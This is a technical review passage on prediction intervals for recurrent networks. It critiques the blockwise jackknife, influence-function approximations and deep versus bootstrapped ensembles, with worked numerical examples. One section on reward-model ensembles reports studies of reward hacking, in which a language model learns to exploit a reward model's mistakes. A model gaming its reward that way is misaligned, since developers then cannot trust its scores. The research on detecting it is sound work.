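$$r_t^{(i)} = \big|\,y_t^{(i)} - f_t(x_{1:t}^{(i)};\hat\theta_{-ij})\,\big|.$$

For a new sequence x*, every refitted network makes its own prediction, and the method adds the matching residual to it and subtracts it. The interval at step t is

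$$C_t = \Big[\,\hat Q^-_\alpha\big\{f_t(x^*_{1:t};\hat\theta_{-ij}) - r_t^{(i)}\big\}_{i=1}^{n},\;\; \hat Q^+_\alpha\big\{f_t(x^*_{1:t};\hat\theta_{-ij}) + r_t^{(i)}\big\}_{i=1}^{n}\Big],$$

where Q̂⁻ picks the ⌊α(n+1)⌋-th smallest of the n values and Q̂⁺ the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest. The formula comes from the jackknife+, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, developed for ordinary regression. The classical jackknife puts the same margin around the original model's prediction for every input. Using the refitted models' own predictions widens the interval where deleting a little data would have changed the answer.

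Suppose there are four training sequences and α = 0.2, so the interval runs from the smallest prediction minus residual to the largest prediction plus residual. The refitted networks predict 10, 11, 12 and 13 for a new patient, and their residuals at this step are 2, 1, 3 and 1. Subtracting gives 8, 10, 9 and 12, and adding gives 12, 12, 15 and 14, so the interval is 8 to 15. The predictions alone would have given 10 to 13. The residuals include noise and any other error that shows up on unseen data, so this method avoids the weakness of treating an ensemble's spread as the whole uncertainty.

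At each time step, the formula has one value per training sequence, and with α = 0.1 both limits exist only if the number of sequences, n, is at least nine. A single year of hourly electricity demand is one sequence, so n = 1. As printed, the method can't produce a 90% interval for the most obvious kind of long series, though one could change it to pool residuals from different intervals.

### Thousands of training runs

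Refitting for every combination of sequence and interval takes n·⌊T/K⌋ training runs. For 5,833 patients with K = T, that is 5,833 networks. For 20 hourly series of one year each, with blocks of one week, it is 20 × 52 = 1,040. Alaa and van der Schaar call this infeasible for most applications with large datasets and long sequences. This claim is much easier to accept than the one about deep ensembles, because the number of refits grows with the data, while an ensemble of five needs five runs however long the series is.

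Even the exact jackknife has an inexpensive relative. Barber and colleagues also describe CV+, which divides the n training examples into G equal groups and refits the model once without each group. Its coverage is at least

$$1 - 2\alpha - \frac{2(1-1/G)}{n/G + 1}.$$

With 5,830 sequences in five groups and α = 0.1, this guarantee comes to 79.9%, compared with 80% for the jackknife+, which requires 5,830 refits. Five training runs can therefore provide nearly the same guarantee if the sequences are independent, as different patients' records roughly are. However, each network trains on only 80% of the sequences, so its errors, and hence the intervals, tend to be slightly larger. Alaa and van der Schaar instead keep the thousands of deletions but don't retrain the network for each one.

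### Estimating a refitted network without training it

An influence function estimates how the parameters would change if some of the training data had less weight. Training ends, ideally, at a minimum of the loss, where the gradients of all the training examples cancel out. Removing block B takes its gradient g_B out of the sum, so the remaining data pull the parameters somewhere else. How far they move depends on how sharply the loss curves. The Hessian H, a P × P matrix of second derivatives, describes that curvature. The estimate is

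$$\hat\theta_{-B} \approx \hat\theta + H^{-1} g_B, \qquad g_B = \nabla_\theta L_B(\hat\theta),$$

where L_B is the part of the loss that comes from the block. This is the form in which Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, write it for groups of training points.

A model with one parameter illustrates the formula. Fitting θ to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising half the sum of squared errors gives their mean, 4. Each number adds 1 to the curvature, so H = 4. At θ = 4 the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that deleting it moves θ by −6/4, to 2.5. The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The predicted shift is too small because the formula uses the curvature of all four points, and dividing by 3, the curvature of the remaining points, would give exactly 2.

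Koh and colleagues found this shortfall repeatedly when they removed between 0.25% and 25% of the training data from logistic regression models. The predicted effects ranked the groups well but usually understated their size. The approximation is most likely to be accurate for a tiny deletion, such as one patient out of 5,833. With ten interval blocks, each deletion removes a tenth of the training data, so the error is likely to be largest in the version meant for long series.

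Alaa and van der Schaar's printed formula has the opposite sign. They take the gradient over the data that remain after the deletion, which at the minimum is equal and opposite to the gradient of the deleted block. In the example, their formula would move the mean from 4 up to 5.5, towards the deleted number. The residual for that number would be 4.5, whereas exact refitting gives 8. The mistake may be only in the write-up. If the code followed the printed formula, the residuals would tend to be too small.

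### Avoiding the matrix inverse

Inverting H directly takes work proportional to P³. For a network with a million parameters, H has 10¹² entries and the inversion takes about 10¹⁸ operations. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to avoid this, and the blockwise method adapts its procedure. The procedure needs only the product of H with a vector u, not H itself. That product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction u, and software can compute it in about the same time as a gradient.

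The inverse then comes from a series. If all the eigenvalues of H lie between 0 and 1,

$$H^{-1} = I + (I-H) + (I-H)^2 + \dots$$

For a single number, H = 0.5, the partial sums are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, which is 1/0.5. Applied to the gradient g, the same sum becomes a recursion that starts from u₀ = g:

$$u_s = g + (I - H_s)\,u_{s-1}.$$

Here H_s is the Hessian for one randomly sampled training sequence, which on average approximates the Hessian of the whole dataset, and u_v is the estimate of H⁻¹g after v steps. For interval blocks, Alaa and van der Schaar sample only the steps before the deleted interval, because the deletion does not affect the hidden states there.

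The recursion converges slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat. When H has an eigenvalue of 0.01, a hundred steps still leave out 36% of the answer in that direction. With an eigenvalue of −0.1, each step multiplies the last term by 1.1, so the sum grows without limit. Negative eigenvalues can occur because a neural network's loss isn't convex and training often stops before reaching a minimum. Alaa and van der Schaar divide the loss by H's largest eigenvalue, to bring the others below 1, and add a damping constant λ to every eigenvalue. Damping makes the recursion converge if λ is large enough, but it also changes the result. With an eigenvalue of 0.01 and λ = 0.01, the estimated change in that direction is half of what it should be.

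The claimed computational complexity is O(nP + vP), where nP is for the initial gradients and vP is for the v steps of the recursion, with v at most n − 1. Alaa and van der Schaar say the sequence length T is absent because the method reuses gradients from training. But each step of the recursion multiplies a Hessian by a new vector, and training never computed those products. For a recurrent network, each product requires a pass through the sampled time steps, so the computation should grow with T, as it does for a gradient.

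The figure also covers only one deleted block, and the algorithm repeats the calculation for every block. If v were 100, 5,833 patients would require 583,300 products, as many as 100 passes through the training data. The paper lists a training run as ten passes, so the shortcut would take roughly as much computation as training ten networks. That is far less than training 5,833 networks, but more than training an ensemble of five.

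*Discriminative Jackknife* reports another weakness of the approximation. In one test, most of the training points from a noisy cubic curve lay near zero, so the intervals should have widened towards the edges. They did when Alaa and van der Schaar included second-order terms, which correct for how the effect of a deletion changes with its size. With first-order terms alone, the intervals had the same width everywhere. The method for recurrent networks uses only first-order terms, so its intervals may be little wider for an unusual patient than for a familiar one.

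### What the theorem promises

The coverage theorem says that if K equals the mixing time, then at every step t and for every forecast horizon,

$$\mathbb{P}(y_t \in C_t) \ge 1 - 2\alpha,$$

provided that the networks really are refitted. Alaa and van der Schaar say that the influence-function version reaches its target only so far as it estimates the refitted parameters well, which depends on properties of the loss such as convexity. The method they ran therefore has no guarantee of its own.

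Jackknife+ intervals built with α = 0.1 have a target coverage of 90%, but the theorem guarantees only 80%. Guaranteeing 90% requires α = 0.05, which makes the intervals wider. Barber and colleagues proved that the factor of 2 can't be removed without further assumptions, because coverage comes close to 1 − 2α for some data and fitting methods. They expect such cases to be rare and the jackknife+ to usually reach its target. The guarantee also applies to each step separately. If misses were independent, 90% coverage at each of ten steps would give a 35% chance that all ten intervals contain the true values.

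The proof cuts each sequence into segments of length T₀, treats the segments as independent data points, and applies Barber and colleagues' theorem to them. The independence does not follow from the definition of T₀. If each reading in a series is the sum of that day's random shock and the previous day's, readings two days apart share no shock, so T₀ = 2. But the last reading of one two-day segment and the first of the next are only a day apart, and their correlation is 0.5. A trend would also be a problem, because the theorem needs exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the data points is equally probable. Neither problem arises when the segments are whole sequences from unrelated patients, so the argument is sound for many short sequences but shaky for a few long ones.

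### A thousand simulated sequences

In both of their experiments, Alaa and van der Schaar set K = T and did not test interval blocks. With that setting, a single interval covered the whole sequence, so the method amounted to deleting one sequence at a time.

The simulated data had 1,000 training sequences of ten steps, generated by

$$y_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t} 0.9^k x_k + \epsilon_t .$$

The noise ε_t had either the same variance at every step or a variance of t/10, which made later steps harder to predict. The network was a plain recurrent network with a single layer of 20 units. The intervals widened over time in the second case and stayed level in the first, as they should. They vanished when there was no noise and grew as the variance increased from 0 to 4.

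The two rival methods were a quantile network, which learns the lower and upper limits of the interval directly, and a dropout network, the recurrent form of Monte Carlo dropout. With few training sequences, the quantile network's intervals covered too few of the true values. The dropout network's intervals hardly changed with the amount of noise, and they also covered too few of the true values when the noise was strong. The blockwise jackknife reached its 90% coverage target at every noise level and training-set size tested.

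### Nearly six thousand hospital stays

The intensive-care records came from the public database MIMIC-III and covered 5,833 stays of four to ten days by patients on antibiotics. The networks used five measurements a day to predict the next day's white blood cell count, which is normally between 4 and 10 billion per litre. Antibiotics can stop the count rising too high but may push it too low, so a doctor would want to know whether both ends of the prediction interval are safe.

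The table's last two columns show how precisely the interval's lower limit identified counts below 4 and how precisely its upper limit identified counts above 10.

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Coverage (target 90%) | Average interval length | Precision, low counts | Precision, high counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile network | 22.39 | 83.6% | 8.29 | 66% | 42% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 20.32 | 49.2% | 3.99 | 66% | 50% |
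| Blockwise jackknife | 20.24 | 94.4% | 13.18 | 67% | 48% |

Only the blockwise jackknife reached the target coverage. It is applied to a trained network, so it didn't change the network's accuracy, while the quantile network had a larger error. Alaa and van der Schaar say the jackknife reached the target without being overly conservative. But the intervals' average length, 13.18, is more than twice the width of the normal range, so a typical interval can't show that a patient's count will stay normal. The better coverage also did little to improve the precision scores, and dropout scored slightly higher on high counts.

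The errors in the table are oddly large compared with the intervals. If the intervals were all about the same length and centred on the predictions, 94.4% of the errors would be below 6.6. The other errors would have to be around 80 for the root-mean-square error to reach 20.24. If both columns use the same units, a few extreme counts must account for most of the error, and the difference between 20.24 and 20.32 is weak evidence about accuracy for ordinary patients.

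The competing methods' low coverage may come partly from how their intervals were built. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), which introduced Monte Carlo dropout, gives the predictive variance as the variance among repeated predictions plus a noise term. Alaa and van der Schaar describe intervals based only on the variance among predictions. If that variance is 1 and the noise variance is 3, a proper 90% interval extends 3.29 to either side. An interval that leaves out the noise extends 1.645 and contains the observed value 59% of the time. The same omission would explain why the dropout intervals hardly responded to noise in the simulations.

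The appendix is inconsistent about the quantile network's interval. One passage bases the limits on α/2, as a 90% interval requires, but another places them at the α and 1 − α quantiles, which are the 10th and 90th percentiles for α = 0.1. An interval between those percentiles should contain the truth 80% of the time, so coverage of 83.6% would then not be a failure.

Each method's single coverage figure is also an average over all days, so it doesn't show whether the intervals reached the target at every time step, as Alaa and van der Schaar require.

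### The ensemble nobody trained

The two experiments include no deep ensemble baseline and no sequence longer than ten steps, so they provide no evidence about whether ensembles are infeasible on long series. They do suggest that a small ensemble was easily feasible on these data. A plain recurrent network with 20 units and five inputs has about 540 parameters, few enough for an ordinary computer to invert the Hessian directly in less than a second. For one figure on the simulated data, Alaa and van der Schaar trained five recurrent networks, one for each noise level, as many as the 2017 recipe requires.

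*Discriminative Jackknife* tested deep ensembles on four small regression datasets. The ensembles' intervals aimed for 90% coverage but reached 0% on the yacht data, 19.4% on Boston housing, 23.6% on the energy data and 21.8% on the robot arm. The jackknife covered at least 93.8% on all four. The ensembles were trained on squared error and took their uncertainty only from the variance of the networks' predictions, so their intervals left out the noise in the data. The yacht ensemble also fitted poorly. Its mean squared error was 327.74, a typical error of 18.1, compared with 2.78 for the five networks that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained on squared error. These results are therefore weak evidence about the 2017 method, in which each network also outputs a variance.

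A much larger ensemble of recurrent networks already existed for the same hospital database, MIMIC-III. Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues at Google trained the 200 LSTMs that disagreed about individual patients in *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records* (2019). They grouped the records into one-day blocks, tuned one network, then trained copies that differed only in their random seed. Alaa and van der Schaar cite this work in their introduction as a reason why doctors need uncertainty estimates. An ensemble of 200 is large, so their claim can't hold for recurrent networks in general. It could still hold for long series, or for groups with less computing power than Google.

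Dusenberry and colleagues found that a single network with probability distributions over its embeddings, the layer that turns medical codes into numbers, captured model uncertainty more efficiently than an ensemble. This supports the claim that ensembles are inefficient, which is more defensible than the claim that they are infeasible.

Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar wrote in *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting* (2021) that the blockwise jackknife "does not scale beyond small datasets". They ran the method with only one random seed per setting because of limited resources.

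## Whether resampled data or random starts should create the spread

The blockwise jackknife measures uncertainty by changing the training data, which shows how much a prediction depends on the examples that happened to be collected. The 2017 recipe for deep ensembles trains every network on the same data from a different random start, so the spread shows how much the prediction depends on chance during training.

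### Resampling and bagging

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, approximates how much an estimate would vary if the whole dataset were collected again many times. It recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of a single dataset, drawn with replacement as for a bagged ensemble, and measures the variation among the results.

The numbers 4, 6, 8 and 14 have a mean of 8. The resample 4, 4, 8, 14 has a mean of 7.5, and the resample 6, 8, 14, 14 has a mean of 10.5. Over all possible resamples, the means have a standard deviation of 1.87, which estimates how far the mean would typically move with four new numbers.

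Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, averages the predictions of models trained on such resamples. On average, a resample of a large dataset includes 37% of the examples once, 18% twice and 8% three or more times. Together these make up the 63% mentioned earlier, and the resample leaves out the other 37%.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite Leo Breiman's result that the error of a random forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees, has an upper bound that depends on how accurate the trees are and how strongly they are correlated. Bagging makes members less correlated but also less accurate. An ensemble's squared error is its members' average squared error minus their spread. For example, if bagging raises the spread from 1 to 1.5 but the members' average error from 3 to 4, the ensemble's error rises from 2 to 2.5. Networks already differ through their random starts, so they have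 less to gain from bagging than trees do.

Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, found that resampling had no benefit over simpler baselines, even after they adjusted for the obvious explanation, that each resample contains fewer unique examples. They question whether randomizing the data is a useful source of uncertainty in deep learning. Lakshminarayanan also co-wrote the original deep ensembles paper, so this isn't an independent check. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, object that Nixon's group tested only small ensembles on problems with little noise, and scored each prediction separately.

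### What random starts leave out

Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that the 2017 recipe also fails in linear regression, where the loss has a single minimum and every random start therefore leads to the same line. Five members agree exactly whether they are fitted to ten noisy points or a million, so the ensemble shows no epistemic uncertainty in either case. Neural networks have many minima, so their ensemble members differ, but nothing guarantees that they differ as much as networks trained on fresh data would.

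Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, treat each member's prediction as the truth plus one error from the data, which all members share, and one from its own training run. The variance of the ensemble's average is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu_*) = \sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{start}}}{M}.$$

Adding members shrinks only the part of the variance that comes from random starts. On simulated data about concrete strength, Sluijterman and colleagues estimated σ²_data at 6.02 and σ²_start at 6.45. With five members, the starts contribute only 1.29 to the total variance of 7.31, and the data contribute the other 82%. The members' spread doesn't measure the data's contribution. It comes to about 6.45, which is close to the correct total only because the two sources are about equally large here.

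Their remedy, the bootstrapped deep ensemble, trains an ordinary ensemble and saves a copy of each member after 70% of its training. Each fully trained member predicts a mean and a variance for every training input. The method draws new answers from those distributions, so an input with mean 14 and standard deviation 2 might get the answer 15.6 instead of the observed 13. For each member, it then repeats the last 30% of training from the saved copy, using the new answers. Statisticians call this kind of simulation from a fitted model a parametric bootstrap.

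A copy that is already 70% trained will probably end up in the same minimum as the original, so the difference between them comes mainly from the new answers. Writing μ̃_m for the retrained member's prediction, the estimate and the resulting interval are

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{data}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \tilde\mu_m)^2, \qquad \mu_* \pm t\,\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \hat\sigma^2_{\text{start}}/M},$$

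where t comes from Student's t-distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. The forecast still comes from the original members, so accuracy doesn't suffer. Training takes 30% more computation, and each interval needs 2M passes instead of M.

Checking such intervals requires knowing the true curve. Sluijterman and colleagues fitted a random forest to each of eight public datasets, treated the forest as the truth, and simulated 100 new datasets from it. The table gives results for 80% confidence intervals, which should contain the true average outcome, not a new noisy observation. Each score is 100 times the mean squared gap between 80% and the coverage at each test input. A score of zero is perfect, and intervals that never contained the truth would score 64.

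| Simulated dataset | Bootstrapped deep ensemble | Deep ensemble | Naive bootstrap (bagging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 7.8 | 11 | 18 |
| Concrete | 2.6 | 8.2 | 33 |
| Energy | 4.0 | 6.7 | 37 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.63 | 62 |
| Naval propulsion | 2.1 | 3.6 | 59 |
| Power plant | 8.5 | 12 | 33 |
| Yacht | 11 | 14 | 22 |
| Wine quality | 0.89 | 2.6 | 8.6 |

Retraining improved the confidence intervals on seven of the eight datasets and the intervals for new observations on six. On the concrete dataset, the typical gap from 80% coverage fell from 29 percentage points to 16, which is still large. When all the members are wrong in the same direction, redrawing the answers doesn't reveal the error, and coverage can be very low.

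Bagging did far worse, with a root-mean-square error often about 20% larger. Sluijterman and colleagues attribute this to each member effectively having less data. On the robot arm, its intervals almost never contained the truth, although they were nearly as wide as the deep ensemble's (0.12 against 0.14), so they must have been centred in the wrong place. These results support the 2017 decision against bagging, but they do not show that variation from the data is unimportant.

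On a large protein dataset, Sluijterman and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on identical targets with 50 trained on different simulated targets. Below about 5,000 training points, the data contributed more variance than the random starts. As the number of training points N grew, the data's contribution shrank roughly as 1/√N, more slowly than the 1/N classical theory predicts.

### When the noise is uneven

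Dwaracherla and colleagues tested resampling together with prior functions, which are fixed random networks added to each member's output. Training fits the sum to the data, but the random network still affects the sum far from the data. In linear regression, adding a prior function is equivalent to pulling each member towards its own random draw from the prior, as the anchored ensembles of Pearce and colleagues do.

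In the earlier one-parameter example, anchoring alone gave the members a variance of 1/4 instead of 1/2. Adding random noise of variance 1 to the data's estimate, separately for each member, supplies the missing 1/4. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear regression with the right settings, an infinite ensemble with random anchors and noisy copies of the answers matches the Bayesian posterior exactly.

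More variable anchors could also make up the shortfall, but the variance they need depends on the noise. They need variance 11 if the data determine the parameter with variance 0.1, but only 1.1 if the data determine it with variance 10. No single setting suits both clean and noisy regions, so resampling is most useful when the signal-to-noise ratio varies across inputs.

The benefit appeared mainly in joint predictions, which give probabilities to several outcomes together. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. Each toss has a 50% chance of heads, as with a fair coin, but the chance of two heads in a row is 50% instead of 25%. Scoring each toss separately can't distinguish a forecast for this coin from one for a fair coin. An electricity supplier planning for a whole cold week needs joint predictions, but the coverage that Alaa and van der Schaar require applies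 to each time step separately.

Dwaracherla and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, resampling did not improve ten-member ensembles once they had well-tuned prior functions, and keeping only a random half of the examples for each member made them worse. When they gave wrong labels to a quarter of the images in five of the ten classes, keeping 75% or 90% of the examples for each member clearly improved joint predictions, and keeping 90% also improved individual predictions. Nixon and colleagues' negative result may therefore not carry over to noisy data.

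### Measuring the seed part and the resampling part

Jain and Bates separated the two sources of uncertainty in classifiers. They start from the Bayesian mutual information between the label and the network's parameters. For a large number n of training examples, they prove that it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_k \frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k},$$

where p_k is the true probability of class k and σ_k²/n is the variance of its estimate. With two classes this equals the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p). A standard deviation of 0.05 therefore amounts to 0.005 nats when the true probability is 0.5, but 0.026 nats when it is 0.95. The same wobble matters more when the outcome is nearly certain, because more data could then remove most of the doubt.

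They also prove that a bootstrap estimate approaches this Bayesian quantity as n grows. One trains networks on resampled datasets and computes the mutual information from their predictions. Each prediction p(b, s) depends on the resample b and the random seed s, which sets the starting parameters and the data order. Averaging over seeds (E_s) and over resamples (E_b) splits the estimate:

$$I = \underbrace{H(E_b E_s\, p) - E_b H(E_s\, p)}_{\text{resampling part}} + \underbrace{E_b\big[H(E_s\, p) - E_s H(p)\big]}_{\text{seed part}}.$$

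Suppose two networks trained on one resample give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and two trained on another give 0.7 and 0.3. The resample averages, 0.7 and 0.5, are close, so the resampling part is only 0.021 nats. The networks within each resample differ more, so the seed part is 0.092 nats. A deep ensemble estimates the seed part, but trains its networks on the full dataset instead of a resample.

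For each of three of their four tasks, Jain and Bates made 25 resampled datasets and trained 25 networks on each, plus 25 on the full data, for a total of 650 networks per task. For ImageNet, they used ten instead of 25. The ratios in the table are the slopes of lines through the origin that they fitted across the test points.

| Dataset | Training examples | Resampling part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation, deep ensemble and seed part |
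|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| News articles | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The seed part was larger everywhere, which Jain and Bates offer as the reason deep ensembles work. The margin varied a lot. Dividing the deep-ensemble ratio by the sum of both parts suggests that an ensemble captured about 88% of the total on CIFAR-10 but only about half on skin lesions.

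These figures used a gentle form of resampling, which gives every example a random positive weight and leaves none out. The ordinary bootstrap raised the CIFAR-10 ratio to 0.24 and the news ratio to 0.47, but lowered the skin-lesion ratio slightly, to 0.61. Training on 5% of CIFAR-10 gave 0.21, so resampling mattered more with a small dataset but still did not dominate. The ratios are also biased slightly upward, because an average over a limited number of seeds still contains some seed noise. By a rough variance calculation, this noise adds 0.04 to the ratio with 25 seeds and 0.10 with ten, the number used on ImageNet.

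The theory gives less support to deep ensembles than the experiments do. The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters describes the data exactly, that no other setting far from it fits as well, and that training finds the best fit. Neural networks violate the second assumption, since swapping two hidden units gives another, equally good fit. More seriously, under these assumptions training would always find essentially the same best fit, so the seed would hardly matter and the resampling part would be nearly the whole estimate. The seed parts are large, so these networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, and the theorem can't establish that their seed part approximates Bayesian uncertainty. Jain and Bates acknowledge that correct specification and identifiable parameters are doubtful assumptions for deep networks.

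Jain and Bates's conclusion seems to conflict with Sluijterman and colleagues' finding that data variation dominates in small regression datasets. Noise probably explains part of the difference, because most CIFAR-10 images have clear labels while the regression targets were noisy. The two groups also ask different questions. Jain and Bates describe the variation of single networks, but averaging five networks divides the variance from seeds by about five and does not reduce the variance from resampling. At the skin-lesion ratio of 0.66, the data would then account for about 77% of the variance in the averaged forecast. Jain and Bates suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would, but this advice suits someone with one network better than someone who already has five.

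### Resampling a series

All of these experiments treat training examples as independent, but readings in a time series depend on one another. Drawing them one at a time destroys the patterns that a recurrent network is supposed to learn. For example, if eight hourly temperatures are 10, 12, 15, 17, 18, 16, 13 and 11, a resample of single readings might be 17, 10, 18, 10, 13, 12, 17 and 11, with jumps of up to 8 degrees in an hour and no daily rise and fall.

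The ordinary bootstrap can fail even for statistics that ignore the order of the readings. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.8 that fades geometrically with distance, the mean of a long series has nine times the variance it would have if the readings were independent. Because the bootstrap draws readings independently, it loses this correlation, and its standard error is a third of the right size.

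Kunsch (1989), in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, extended both methods to such data by using blocks of consecutive readings. With blocks of four, the temperature series has five overlapping blocks, which start at readings 1 to 5. Drawing the third block and then the first gives

$$15,\ 17,\ 18,\ 16 \;\mid\; 10,\ 12,\ 15,\ 17.$$

The order within each block is intact, but the temperature falls by 6 degrees at the join, compared with a largest hourly change of 3 in the real series. Bühlmann (2002), in *Bootstraps for Time Series*, warns that false transitions like this can strongly distort an estimate. The remedy is to form short windows of consecutive readings first and then resample runs of neighbouring windows, so that no window contains a join. For a recurrent network, each window would hold the inputs and the value to predict, and the hidden state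 would restart with every window, which doesn't suit a network meant to carry its state through the whole series.

Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence but leave fewer blocks to choose from. For estimating the variance of a smooth statistic, the best block length grows as the cube root of the series length, so a series eight times as long needs blocks twice as long. Bühlmann notes that the block length has no practical interpretation and that nobody has developed diagnostics for it. The method also needs a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and the standard theory assumes that dependence fades quickly. Electricity demand has trends and seasons, so it isn't stationary without adjustment.

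Moving blocks also underrepresent readings at the ends of the series. In the temperature example, the last reading is in one block and the fifth is in four. A forecaster usually cares most about the latest data, which this procedure draws least often. The documentation of the statistics package arch, *Time-series Bootstraps*, recommends against moving blocks for this reason. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) suggests the stationary bootstrap, which draws blocks of random length, as a solution.

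Block resampling also shares a weakness with bagging, because each network trains on only part of the data. Fifty-two draws with replacement from the 52 weeks of a year include about 33 different weeks on average. The network never trains on the other 19, and one of them may contain the year's only cold spell.

Researchers have nevertheless resampled data for recurrent networks. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) describes training a separate network on each bootstrap sample, and *Automatic Evolution of Machine-Learning based Quantum Dynamics with Uncertainty Analysis* (2022) refits LSTMs on resampled training examples. *Construction of confidence interval for a univariate stock price signal* (2020) compares several block bootstraps for constructing intervals around LSTM forecasts of stock prices.

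The sieve bootstrap avoids blocks by fitting a model to the series and simulating new series from it, using each simulated value to generate the next. Bühlmann argues that sieve methods often do better than blocks for linear and categorical series. A recurrent network with a variance output can simulate series in the same way, which suggests how to adapt bootstrapped deep ensembles to forecasting. The published version draws new targets but keeps the inputs fixed. In forecasting, a target is often a later input, so both would have to change together.

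### Members with a common past

Random starts create less variety when the members start from the same pretrained network. The clearest evidence comes from reward models, networks that score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. Developers train the language model to earn high scores, and it may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models helps with this only if its members make different mistakes.

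*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared pretraining and differed only in the seed for later training. Separate pretraining consistently gave better results. To detect reward hacking, the researchers rescored the answers with a larger reward model. In many cases, the larger model's scores fell during training against an ensemble with shared pretraining, even as the training objective improved. Such drops were least common with separate pretraining. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that some failures appeared in every member even with separate pretraining.

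Resampling the later training data doesn't solve the problem either. In 2022, Gleave and Irving trained bootstrap ensembles of reward models and found that the ensembles' uncertainty was only weakly related to their errors. Choosing new training examples by that uncertainty worked no better than choosing at random. They suspected the members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained language model.

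The reward-model comparison doesn't show whether seeds or data made the difference. Pretraining stopped before completing one pass through the text, so members with different pretraining seeds were also trained on different text. In two of Jain and Bates's tasks, the members shared their pretraining. The news classifiers all started from one pretrained language model, and the skin-lesion classifiers all used features from one pretrained image network. Neither the seed part nor the resampling part includes uncertainty about that shared pretraining. Recurrent networks trained from scratch have no shared pretraining to account for.

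### A crossed experiment for recurrent networks

Jain and Bates's design would work for LSTMs. Ten resamples with ten seeds each, plus ten networks on the full data, come to 110 training runs, about half as many as the 200 LSTMs that Dusenberry and colleagues trained on hospital records. One would resample whole patients for hospital stays, which avoids the trouble with blocks, and runs of windows for long series. Varying the number of patients and the length of the series would show when the variance from resampling becomes too large to ignore. In a five-member ensemble, it accounts for half of the forecast's variance when it is 0.2 times the variance from seeds.

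Simulations could test whether block resampling reproduces the variation between fresh series, which real data can't show because there is only one history to observe. One would generate many series from a known process with noise that changes over time, train LSTMs on each, and compare the variation between them with what the block and sieve bootstraps give from a single series. The same simulations could compare coverage at every time step for three ensembles that need about the same computation: five ordinary members, five bagged members, and four members with the extra 30% of retraining. If the retrained members came closest to the target coverage, especially on short or noisy series, that would be a good reason to add resampling to the 2017 recipe while still training on the full data.

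## How training cost grows with sequence length

Whether a crossed experiment with 110 LSTMs is practical depends on how long each one takes to train. On a single machine, the experiment takes less than a day at ten minutes per run and eleven months at three days per run. For recurrent networks, much of this difference in training time comes from the length of the training sequences.

### Backpropagation through time

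To compute a gradient, backpropagation through time (BPTT) treats the recurrent network as a very deep ordinary network with one layer per time step, in which every layer has the same parameters. A forward pass computes the states h₁ to h_T in order. A backward pass then finds δ_t, the rate at which the total loss changes with the state h_t, including the effect of h_t on all later steps:

$$\delta_t = \delta_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t} + \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_t}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial\theta}.$$

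Take a network with one parameter, h_t = θh_{t−1} + x_t, with θ = 0.5, a starting state of 0 and three inputs of 1. The states are 1, 1.5 and 1.75. If the target for the final state is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to the final state is δ₃ = −0.25. Each step back multiplies this by 0.5, so δ₂ = −0.125 and δ₁ = −0.0625. Multiplying each δ by the state before it gives −0.375, −0.125 and 0. These sum to a gradient of −0.5, so training should raise θ.

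The backward pass uses the forward states in reverse order, so standard BPTT keeps them all in memory. An LSTM with 100 units produces about 600 numbers per step (four gate values, a cell state and an output for each unit). For a batch of 100 sequences with 10,000 steps each, that comes to 2.4 GB at 32-bit precision. The parameters of the same LSTM, with five inputs, take 0.17 MB.

The computation needed for training grows in proportion to the sequence length, T, and a backward step usually takes about twice as much as a forward one, according to *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation Through Time* (Gruslys, Munos and colleagues, 2016). Much of the training time is spent waiting, because the steps must run in order. A graphics processor (GPU) can do thousands of calculations at once, but it can't start step 501 until it has the state from step 500. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026)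 points out that the delay of each step adds up over the whole sequence, in both the forward and backward passes. A larger batch gives the processor more to do at each step but doesn't reduce the number of steps.

### Cutting the gradient or recomputing the states

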